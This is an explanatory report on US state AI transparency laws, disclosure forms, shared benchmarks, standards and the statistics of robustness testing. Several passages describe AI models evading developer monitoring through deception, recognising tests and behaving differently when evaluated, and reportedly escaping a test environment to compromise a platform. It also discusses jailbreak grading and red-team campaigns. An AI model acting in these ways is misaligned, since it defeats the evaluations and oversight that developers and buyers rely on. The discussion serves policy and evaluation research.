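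A large developer must publish a safety plan, which the laws call a frontier AI framework. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, lists ten topics the framework must cover. They include how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reviews safeguards before release, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, along with the reasons for it.

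Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved and any other steps taken under the framework. They may put all this in a system card, the long document that developers commonly publish with a new model.

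The laws differ mainly in the details.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework |
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | As in California |
| Format of risk summaries | None specified | None specified | Machine-readable |
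| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after it has reason to believe that one occurred |
| First annual summary of incidents due | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks and transparency reports required by California and New York identical. The topics are the same, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail", which may give New York's regulator grounds to reject a vague framework that would pass in California. New York and Illinois can both fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois also requires annual independent audits from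 2028.

Developers must report four types of critical safety incident to the state: harm from a catastrophic risk; theft of or tampering with a model's weights (its trained numerical parameters) that leads to death or injury; loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury; and deception by a model to evade its developer's monitoring, if it materially increases catastrophic risk. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Developers need not report a theft of weights as a theft if it has not yet hurt anyone, although early warning would be useful.

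Large developers also send the state summaries, every three months by default, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The public cannot obtain these summaries or the incident reports through records requests. The annual summaries of incidents will be anonymised and aggregated, so a buyer may never learn which model was involved in an incident.

The hospital therefore gets little direct help, because a missed heart attack does not count as a catastrophic risk and the duties fall on the company that trained the underlying model, not on the triage vendor. The hospital can at least check whether that model officially supports Spanish and whether its developer restricts medical use. To learn how often the assistant misses emergencies, it would need a different rule covering the vendor and ordinary errors.

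### How consistent the published information is

California's legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of their reporting was consistent or sufficient. It called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". New York's legislature adopted nearly the same finding in the version signed in 2026. In these findings, neither legislature named a developer, identified a missing item or scored any document, and New York's wording follows California's too closely to count as independent evidence. Research reviewed by Erlei and colleagues similarly found that model cards, shorter documents that describe a model and its limits, vary widely in how informative and usable they are.

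SB 53 made reporting mandatory but did little to standardise it. Two developers can cover the same ten topics at very different lengths, with different tests and different definitions of success. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should carry out the law, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) treat the right level of detail for frameworks as an open choice. So nearly a year after the law took effect, the state still has no settled standard for how fully a developer must cover each topic. They also say that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

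AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That pace is a good reason not to write a particular safeguard into law, but a weaker reason to let each company decide how to report an error rate. A common reporting form leaves companies free to choose how they build their products, and an agency can revise the form more easily than a legislature can revise a statute.

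### What a fixed form makes possible

A common form with separate boxes for the number of emergencies tested and the number missed would let readers compare how often AI assistants miss emergencies. Without one, a vendor's system card might state that its assistant missed 14 emergencies in a test of 2,000 cases, while a rival's card states that its assistant missed 2% of emergencies. If only 400 of the 2,000 cases were emergencies, the first assistant missed 3.5% of them, but a reader who divided 14 by 2,000 would get 0.7% and wrongly conclude that it did better than its rival. The card might give the number of emergencies only on page 90, or omit it.

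With fixed fields, a hospital group could use software to list in seconds every assistant that an outsider had tested in Spanish, compare an assistant's spring and summer versions, or match reported incidents to version numbers. Readers would also see any empty field, and could challenge it more easily than a missing grade at one of the Arizona restaurants, where posting grades was optional.

Illinois has gone furthest towards a common form. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". However, the Act does not define "machine-readable" or list any fields. One company could publish a table with a row for each test, while another could publish three paragraphs of prose. Software could open both files but compare very little of their content.

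The Act also lets a system card satisfy the duty to publish the summaries. That provision does not mention the separate duty to make them machine-readable, so a developer with a conventional card apparently still needs a machine-readable version. It is unclear whether an ordinary PDF with searchable text would qualify.

The Illinois emergency management agency, which administers the Act, could publish a recommended template at little cost. Making the template compulsory might be harder. In both Illinois and New York, the responsible agency can prescribe the form of a separate registration statement and require any information it chooses. But the items listed in the statutes are company names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer might object if an agency used the statement to collect test results. New York's new office might also be able to require the template through its power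 to make rules.

Comparable information is worth money to a buyer even if the product stays the same. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, express the value of an AI investment as

*E*(*X*) − λσ(*X*),

where *E*(*X*) is the expected return, σ(*X*) measures how widely the return might vary, and λ is the buyer's dislike of uncertainty. Suppose a hospital expects to gain $500,000 from the assistant, with a σ of $200,000 and a λ of 1. The purchase is worth $300,000 to it. If comparable reports reduce σ to $120,000 and leave the expected gain unchanged, the value rises to $380,000, so the reports are worth $80,000 to this one hospital.

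Reports can also contain bad news that lowers the expected gain, which is useful to the hospital but unwelcome to the vendor. The formula normally includes only the buyer's gains and losses, so it leaves out the reports' value to patients. Tomei and colleagues argue that insurers, investors and purchasing departments all need the same standardised facts, and accept that a common form will lose some detail about each risk.

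### An experiment with partial and full disclosure

Erlei and colleagues tested how people use such information. They recruited 330 people online, and each made ten decisions in each of three tasks: judging whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, deciding whether to approve a loan, and judging whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents.

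Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Participants learned after each decision whether the answer was correct. The program then replaced all ten systems, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had done well in testing despite poor training data. Fifty people took part in each of the six combinations of disclosure level and number of bad systems. Another 30 people faced nine bad systems with full disclosure, which added a rating of data quality that let them identify the one good system with certainty.

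The case with six bad systems shows how much an imperfect score can help. Erlei and colleagues assumed that people working alone would be right 55% of the time and so earn 16.5 coins per decision on average. A good system earns 27 coins on average and a bad one 4.5. Without scores, a participant who delegates to a random system can expect to gain, compared with working alone,

0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 − 16.5 = −3 coins.

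With scores, the participant can choose a system with a high one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is good is

(0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 2/3.

Counting gives the same answer: four good systems and two bad ones have high scores. The expected gain is now

2/3 × 27 + 1/3 × 4.5 − 16.5 = +3 coins.

Delegating has gone from a losing choice to a winning one, although a third of the high-scoring systems are still bad.

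Participants without scores delegated too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common, and their estimates of the share of bad systems hardly improved over the 30 decisions. Experience was a poor substitute for disclosure, even though participants got immediate feedback, which few buyers of real systems get.

Accuracy scores did not significantly change how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems. The scores reduced the odds that a delegated decision went to a bad system by about 91% when three of the ten systems were bad, 60% when six were and 55% when nine were. Over ten decisions, participants with scores earned 36 more coins with three bad systems and 24 more with six, equivalent to about 1.2 and 0.8 extra correct answers. With nine bad systems they earned 8 more coins, a difference that could have been due to chance.

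Full disclosure helped much more in that worst market, raising earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions compared with no disclosure. But fully informed participants still delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were 90% accurate, and earned around 20% less than they would have by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust of AI may explain this, but the experiment did not test these explanations.

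An experiment by Erlei and colleagues supports requiring developers to publish a few comparable numbers soon, but it does not show that buyers are better off without fuller disclosure. The researchers conclude that lightweight disclosure rules may work better than exhaustive reporting, partly because people with partial disclosure and three bad systems earned about as much as people with full disclosure and nine bad systems. But those two groups faced very different markets. In the same market, full disclosure raised earnings by 91 coins and partial disclosure by 8.

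The size of the gains is weak evidence of what would happen in real purchases. Each task had two possible answers, so a bad system that was right 15% of the time did far worse than a coin toss, and few vendors could sell such a product for long. Participants also knew how often the score was misleading, paid nothing for the score and faced sellers who could not change their behaviour. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that safety and robustness, which depend on context and rare cases, are harder than accuracy to reduce to a label.

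### Selective reports, overload, secrets and unproven claims

Developers can mislead buyers with accurate numbers. Tomei and colleagues cite a catalogue of 43 questionable practices that make AI systems look better than they are. Suppose the triage assistant misses 3% of emergencies on average, and the vendor tests it five times, each time on 400 new emergencies. The best of the five results would typically be about 2% by chance alone. A vendor that published only that result would understate the miss rate by a third.

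A common form can counter this by asking for the number of runs and the result of each. A vendor that ran five tests would have to report all five or lie. The three state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and a similar prohibition could cover ordinary error rates. Another problem is that companies will work hardest on whatever the form measures. Erlei and colleagues note that public report cards for health care providers led some to be more selective about their patients. An agency can change some of the questions from time to time, though this makes results harder to compare from year to year.

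Publishing more information can also make it harder to understand. A ward manager will not read a 200-page system card, and Erlei and colleagues warn that too many quality indicators may overwhelm lay users while still helping experts. A vendor could instead publish half a dozen standard figures for the ward manager and the detailed results for the hospital's statistician, both drawn from the same file. Erlei and colleagues also suggest showing the key figures where users make the decision instead of in separate documentation. That would suit a busy ward, though it would not remove the reluctance to delegate that even fully informed participants showed.

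Protecting trade secrets is harder. Publishing an error rate reveals little about how a vendor built its product, but publishing the test cases may reveal confidential data or let rivals train on them. Details of a frontier model's dangerous capabilities could also help attackers. All three state laws let developers make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

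These conditions make redactions easier to question later, but a buyer still cannot tell whether a redacted paragraph contains a valuable technique or an embarrassing result. If developers give the full version to a regulator in confidence, the regulator keeps its saving, but buyers lose most of theirs. A fixed form could reduce this problem by listing in advance the fields that developers may never redact, such as the number of cases, the number of failures and the version tested.

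Even a complete and candid report is not verification, because it is still the developer's own account. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as part of a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose their evidence and public bodies check it. Disclosure makes checking cheaper because the checker can test a specific claim instead of starting from nothing.

Suppose the triage vendor publishes its result for each of 2,000 test cases, and an outsider reruns 50 of them chosen at random. If the vendor falsified 10% of the results, and the assistant always gives the same answer to the same case, the chance that all 50 look correct is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The outsider would almost certainly detect the deception by rerunning only 2.5% of the cases. If the vendor falsified only 1%, the chance of missing it is about 61%, so detecting smaller deceptions requires a bigger sample.

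This kind of spot check needs results for individual cases. None of the three state laws requires large developers to publish more than summaries of their risk assessments. An outsider who has only a total, such as "14 emergencies missed", cannot pick out cases to compare and would have to repeat much of the test to find a modest error. Even with case-by-case results, an outsider can confirm only the tests that the vendor chose to run. If the vendor never tested the assistant on patients who describe a heart attack as heartburn, the hospital would not know how the assistant handles those patients, even if all 2,000 published results were genuine.

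## Common tests and technical standards

A vendor that chooses its own tests can leave out the ones its product would fail. A common test removes that choice and saves each buyer the expense of designing its own. Standards can also make it cheaper to compare two results or inspect a company's procedures. In debates about AI, "standard" can mean any of four things, and each removes a different cost.

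| | What it fixes | Example from the triage assistant | Cost it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test | What the tester runs | 2,000 patient complaints, each with an urgency that physicians agreed on | Designing a test |
| Measurement standard | How testers run the test and report the result | One attempt per complaint, missed emergencies counted separately, version number stated | Working out whether two results are comparable |
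| Management standard | How the company organises its work | A named manager approves every update and reviews the log of failures | Studying each company's procedures from nothing |
| Safety threshold | Which result counts as a pass | At most 1% of emergencies marked non-urgent | Debating in every purchase how safe is safe enough |

A vendor can meet one kind of standard without meeting the others. For example, it may hold a certificate for its management and still sell an assistant that misses one emergency in ten. Two laboratories may also test an assistant on the same 2,000 complaints and get results that can't be compared, because one gave the assistant three attempts and kept the best.

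### Why a pass mark is hardest to agree

Engineers can agree on a test and on how to report it without agreeing how much danger is acceptable, but setting a pass threshold requires deciding that. Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to triage 40,000 patients a year, including 4,000 emergencies. At one setting, the assistant misses 3% of emergencies and wrongly sends 10% of the other patients to the front of the queue. A more cautious setting misses 1% but wrongly sends 30% to the front. The cautious setting catches 80 more emergencies a year and adds 7,200 false alarms, each of which may delay another patient. Two physicians can accept these figures and still disagree about which setting should pass. A clinic with no triage nurse at night might reasonably accept either setting.

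A threshold also determines which vendors may sell. If the limit is 2% and a vendor's product misses 2.5%, that vendor has far more reason to oppose the limit than to oppose a reporting form.

Test results for frontier models are also hard to turn into a standard. The best models answered about 67% of questions correctly on DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI built with the US government, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). That score does not give the probability that somebody makes a weapon, so it is hard to say which score should block a release.

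In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage calls for a detailed, mutually agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough" for the most capable AI systems, and cites limits on contaminants in food as a model. So far, such standards for AI are mostly proposals. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes a minimum standard for safeguards that consists entirely of defences some developers already use. Developers can hardly call this standard impossible to meet, but current practice is evidence of what companies can afford, which may fall short of what is safe.

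The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, inputs that get round a model's safeguards. The scale rates how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Somebody would still have to decide which rating should stop a release. In August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not disclose the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), so buyers cannot save work by relying on its thresholds.

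### Public software and ready-made tests

In May 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. UK AISI's *Inspect* describes the three parts of a test: a dataset of questions with the right answers or grading instructions, a solver that puts each question to the model and collects its response, and a scorer that marks the response. For the triage assistant, the dataset would be the 2,000 complaints, and the scorer would compare each suggested urgency with the physicians' answer. A tester can run the same test on another company's model by changing the model's name in the command.

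Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, had written its own software before it tried Inspect for three months and switched. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* mentions planned features that would have taken Apollo's staff months to build, and describes earlier collaborations in which moving tests into a partner's software was painful. It also lists drawbacks, including perhaps weeks of work to convert existing tests, slower delivery of new features and less control over the design. An evaluator with few existing tests should gain more from switching because it has less to convert.

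A companion collection, Inspect Evals, supplies finished tests. In September 2025, its maintainers counted more than 90 on a Manifund funding page and noted that the alternative was often unmaintained research code. The count had passed 200 by the time UK AISI published *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* in 2026. The playbook covers what Inspect leaves out: a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to track and audit calls to developers' models, and computers large enough to host models. Each serious evaluator had been building these from scratch. A hospital using this software would still need physicians to decide whether a patient with "heartburn" and a numb arm is an emergency.

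AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, supplies grades as well as test prompts. It covers twelve categories of hazard in chat systems. According to MLCommons, each language has 12,000 public practice prompts and another 12,000 private ones for the official test. Specially tuned AI models judge whether each response breaks the rules, and the system receives one of five grades. "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many violations as a reference system, and "poor" means more than three times as many. Only the top grade, "excellent", has a fixed limit, which requires that fewer than 0.1% of responses break the rules.

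Grading against a reference avoids the argument over how much danger is acceptable, but the grade can be hard to interpret. Suppose the reference system breaks the rules in 2% of responses and a product does so in 1.6%, which earns the product a "good". If MLCommons later adopts a reference with a rate of 1%, the same product becomes "fair" without having changed. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) cautions that the grade is not an absolute measure of safety. The test also misses harm that develops over a long conversation, because it consists of single questions and answers.

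MLCommons (2026) plans to sell developers private tests that they can run before release and condense the results into a risk label for buyers. The backers include Google and Microsoft, which both sell AI systems. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) see a general problem, because the companies that make and sell AI also help design and promote the evaluations that governments then treat as standards.

Singapore's AI Verify began in 2022 as a government testing framework with software. A company checks its system against a set of principles by running technical tests and documenting its procedures, so AI Verify combines a shared test with elements of a management standard. The foundation that now runs it also offers Moonshot, a tool for testing language models that includes many public benchmarks. In 2025 the foundation and Singapore's media regulator ran an assurance pilot that paired 17 organisations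 using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers examined working applications, where much of the effort goes into deciding what could go wrong in the particular business. A shared benchmark does not remove that work, although later testers can reuse a published account of how others did it.

### Guidance on how to measure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works mainly on measurement. Its AI centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 had a new name that included "super intelligence" and was abbreviated to CAISSI. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST has also set out statistical methods for stating how uncertain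 a benchmark score is, and demonstrated them on 22 frontier models. In November it issued a draft on measuring uplift, the extra help a model gives a person with a task, and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public institutes from nine countries and the EU, built on the January draft with *Best Practice* (2026). The paper distinguishes marking responses consistently from wording questions consistently, which testers often confuse. Testers should always mark responses in the same way, because otherwise differences in scores may reflect the marking rather than the models. Whether they should also word every question identically depends on the purpose of the test. If one triage assistant works best with the nurse's notes as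 a list and another with full sentences, identical wording would understate what one of them can do. But a hospital whose staff always type full sentences should test both assistants that way.

The network's guidance covers automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out adversarial attacks, tests of how a model tends to behave, and most of the problems specific to agents, so it gives little help with several of the checks that matter most for robustness. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) finds a similar gap in the American draft and urges NIST to cover reliability as well as capability.

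### Management standards and the presumption of conformity

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, an organisation should manage AI by assessing risks, assigning responsibilities, keeping records, auditing itself and correcting the problems it finds. An outside body can certify that a company does so. A hospital that trusts the certificate can ask vendors fewer questions in a tender. However, the standard does not specify the measurements that would show whether a model stays within acceptable limits, a gap that MLCommons points out in promoting its own tests to fill it. For example, a certified vendor of a triage assistant must have a process for dealing with missed emergencies, but the certificate does not show how many the assistant misses.

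European law gives some standards a much stronger effect. The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, so a vendor that reads only the Act must guess what an authority will accept. The Act therefore uses harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. The Commission reviews each standard after publication and, if it accurately reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may still comply in its own way, but it must then demonstrate that it meets the requirements.

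The presumption saves legal work for both sides. The triage vendor can go through the standard clause by clause instead of paying lawyers to interpret the Act, and an official in Lisbon can use the same list as one in Helsinki. The size of the saving is uncertain because the Commission's estimate of 34%, discussed earlier, rests on a weak survey.

The standards, which the Commission originally asked for by April 2025, are late. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional shortcut. If a draft did well in the Enquiry, when national members comment, the bodies could skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version.

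EN 18286, on quality management systems, has progressed furthest of the drafts. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as intended to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act. It apparently went to a vote that closed on 11 June 2026 (iTeh Standards, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert records its adoption on 12 July and lists it as a harmonised standard in force since 14 October, whereas the iTeh catalogue had marked it "Not Harmonized". A company should check that the Official Journal lists the standard before relying on it, because without that reference it gives no presumption of conformity.

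Even with the reference, EN 18286 would cover only how a company manages quality. The Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness are in another article and need their own standards. The triage vendor could therefore be legally secure on its procedures and still have to justify its error rate.

### One test from design to replacement

Suppose a health agency pays $300,000 for the triage test, or $150 for each of 2,000 complaints with agreed answers. Without it, 40 hospitals would each spend $30,000 a year on their own tests. Running the common test costs each hospital $5,000 a year, so together they save $1 million a year. Subtracting the agency's $300,000 leaves a net saving of $700,000 in the first year.

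The agency publishes the questions so that everyone can inspect them. Physicians find a few wrong answers, and the agency corrects them. Vendors practise on the test, and some of the improvement is real. For example, a vendor that learns its assistant misreads "heartburn" can fix the fault for every patient. But vendors also train on the exact complaints, or on websites that have copied them, so scores rise faster than performance on new patients. Eventually every product scores 98 or 99%, and testers call the test saturated because it no longer distinguishes between the best products.

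The saving can disappear well before that. In the earlier example, a new version had a 20% chance of a serious hidden fault. If a hospital wants that chance below 10% before it buys, the formula given there requires a test that detects at least 56% of such faults. If training against the test reduces its detection rate from 80% to 50%, a clean result leaves the chance at about 11%, so the hospital has to run its own test as well and pays $35,000 instead of $30,000. A hospital that has not noticed the decline is worse off, because it pays $5,000 and believes the chance of a fault is about 5% when it is about 11%.

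The agency can replace the test, but whether that is worthwhile depends on how long each version stays useful and how many hospitals use it. Forty hospitals save $1 million a year, so a $300,000 test pays for itself if it stays useful for about three and a half months. Ten hospitals save only $250,000 a year, so the same test must stay useful for more than fourteen months. A common test for a product with few buyers may therefore never repay its cost.

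Some tests quickly become too easy. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range the UK institute had built, a simulated network for practising attacks, in its first round of use. The money spent on the range was still useful, because the institute learned that the models can do everything the range demands. The institute now needs a harder range to find out how much more they can do.

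### Developers who prepare for the test

A test can fail badly when companies know its procedure in advance, as Volkswagen's diesel cars showed. Regulators measured car emissions in a laboratory, on rollers, following a published driving pattern. Volkswagen's engineers installed software that detected the test from signs such as an unmoving steering wheel and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software by the time the US Environmental Protection Agency made the case public in September 2015. Researchers at West Virginia University had already found the discrepancy by driving cars on the road with portable measuring equipment, on a grant of about $50,000.

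AI developers can get a misleading score by training on a published test, so test makers keep some or all of their questions private. AILuminate withholds half its prompts, and DualChem withholds all 600 of its questions. The testing company Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that they stay out of training data, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and that the company could easily build similar tests in any field the government wanted. Scale has a commercial interest in selling such tests, and each one would need new experts to write and review the questions.

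NIST has begun its own blind testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation. Organisations contribute data or models, and NIST tests the models on data their developers have never seen and publishes the results. NIST's *FAQs* present this as a saving for both data contributors and model developers, since neither has to organise an evaluation. The programme starts with quantum devices, genomics and video, so it will not soon help a hospital choose triage software.

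Keeping test questions secret also has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot correct errors in an answer key they cannot read, so they have to trust the organisation that keeps it. Running a private test over the internet also sends every question to the developer's servers, so the tester needs a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions, or must treat each question as usable only once.

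Replacing some of the questions each year limits the damage from leaks. If the health agency replaced 500 of its 2,000 complaints annually, it would pay $75,000 a year at the original price, and hospitals could use the other 1,500 to compare results from one year to the next. A sudden gap between scores on old and new complaints would also suggest a leak. A product that gets 97% on the old ones and 88% on equally difficult new ones has probably memorized the old ones.

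### Models that recognise the test

A model may recognise a question as part of a test even if it has never seen it before, so keeping questions private does not solve this problem. Test cases tend to be tidier than real ones, with complete notes, invented names and one clear dilemma. Needham and colleagues studied this in 2025 using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have identified the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have become much more capable since then.

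A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. A triage assistant that notices a test but rates the patient exactly as it would on the ward gives a valid result. A test can mislead if the model takes more care, or hides a tendency, when it detects the test. Engineers designed Volkswagen's software to behave differently during emissions tests, but a model could learn to do this in training without anyone intending it, and the developer might be as unaware of it as the buyer.

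Testers can make their cases more realistic, but this is expensive. One set of experiments cost $160,000 in API charges. Realism can also conflict with security. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and compromised the Hugging Face platform. The incident strengthened calls for more realistic tests, but a test environment with real connections gives an escaping model more to attack.

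Checking a system after release avoids the need to imitate real use. The EU responded to the emissions scandal by adding tests on the road, and a hospital could similarly have physicians review a random sample of actual arrivals each month. These cases would not look like a test, because the assistant would have handled them in ordinary use. At $20 a case, reviewing 200 cases a month would cost $48,000 a year, more than the hospital's own test in the earlier example. The hospital would also have to protect patients' records, and by the time it found a fault, some patients would already have waited too long.

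### Tests that miss the buyer's use, and standards that come too early

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index to help people choose a model. It combines four public tests with a new one to measure how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. A hospital might use it to rule out a model that refuses to discuss overdoses, but the index does not measure whether a model misses emergencies. NIST similarly warns that results from its blind tests may not carry over to new data and tasks.

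Buyers therefore need to do some testing of their own. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. Following a ready-made method costs less than inventing one, but the hospital must still supply cases and staff and decide what matters. The common test can reduce this local work. If it eliminates seven of ten products, the hospital needs to try only three on its own patients.

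Setting methods early also risks entrenching weak ones. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argue that creating audit standards can do harm by multiplying inconsistent rules that nobody follows. A speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* says unclear terms can lead to laws and standards that appear to meet their goals but don't. Under the European shortcut, a reviewer who finds a weak method during the Enquiry may have to wait for the next edition to get it changed. In the meantime, companies can build their procedures around that method, which gives them a reason to defend it.

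Who writes a standard also affects the result. According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant questioned the Commission in January 2025 about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on the committee writing the AI Act standards. Small firms and patients' groups can rarely spare someone for years of meetings. Brundage adds that many technical standards are paywalled and little read, so even a company willing to comply has to pay to learn what they require.

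A standards body can limit the harm by giving each version an expiry date and keeping details that date quickly, such as particular attacks, in an annex that it can revise separately. Companies must update their documents and retrain staff after each revision. If an update costs $10,000 and 500 companies follow the standard, revising it every year instead of every three years adds about $3.3 million a year to their costs. That may be worth spending to replace a test method that has stopped finding faults, but it would not be worth spending to reword a chapter on record-keeping.

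## How many trials a robustness claim needs and what automation saves

A test can use sound methods and an accurate answer key and still have too few trials. Measuring an average takes fairly few. If the triage assistant misses about 3% of emergencies, a hospital needs about 1,100 emergencies to measure that rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. Robustness costs more to verify because the failures that matter are rare or appear only in certain conditions, so nearly every trial ends well and the tester learns very little from it.

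Suppose the hospital worries most that the assistant will send home a patient who is having a heart attack. It wants evidence that this happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 emergencies.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

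(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 emergencies without a failure. At 4,000 emergencies a year, collecting them on its own wards would take seven and a half years.

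The table uses invented prices for these tests: $0.10 for a trial that software runs and marks, $5 for a long task by an AI agent, and $20 for a trial that a physician marks.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | At $0.10 each | At $5 each | At $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $30 | $1,500 | $6,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $300 | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $3,000 | $150,000 | $600,000 |
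| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $300,000 | $15 million | $60 million |

These figures are minimums because they assume no failures. With one failure in *n* trials, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the hospital would need about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. A product must also be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. An assistant that fails once in 20,000 emergencies is twice as safe as the hospital requires, but has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

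*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to eight widely used sets of safety tests. The largest has 2,100 questions, so a perfect result rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 700. A model that fails once in 10,000 tries would still get a perfect result 81% of the time. But seven of the eight sets are long enough to rule out failure rates of 1 in 100 or higher. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and asks developers to state which failure rates a perfect result rules out.

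### When trials are not independent

The rule of three assumes that each trial is an independent random draw from the situations the product will face. Test writers often save money by making many versions of one complaint, and an assistant that handles one version will probably handle the rest. As a rough correction, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 versions and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 30,000 trials then count as only about 8,800 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,900.

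Deliberate attackers search for failures that random testing can miss. If one phrasing in a million moves a healthy patient to the front of the queue, a test of 30,000 random complaints will miss it 97% of the time, but somebody who finds it can use it every week and post it online. Changes in use can cause a similar problem without an attacker, for example when more of next year's patients speak a language that the test left out.

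Testers can also hire attackers, but they have to count the results differently because each attempt builds on the last. Kaur therefore treats an expert's whole campaign of a hundred prompts as one trial. That trial can still be very informative. In Kaur's illustration, a method breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so if it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With random prompts, testers would need about 4,400 results without a failure to shift the odds as far between a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 2,000. To use the expert's result this way, the tester must know both percentages, which means first trying the method on models already known to be unsafe and on acceptable ones.

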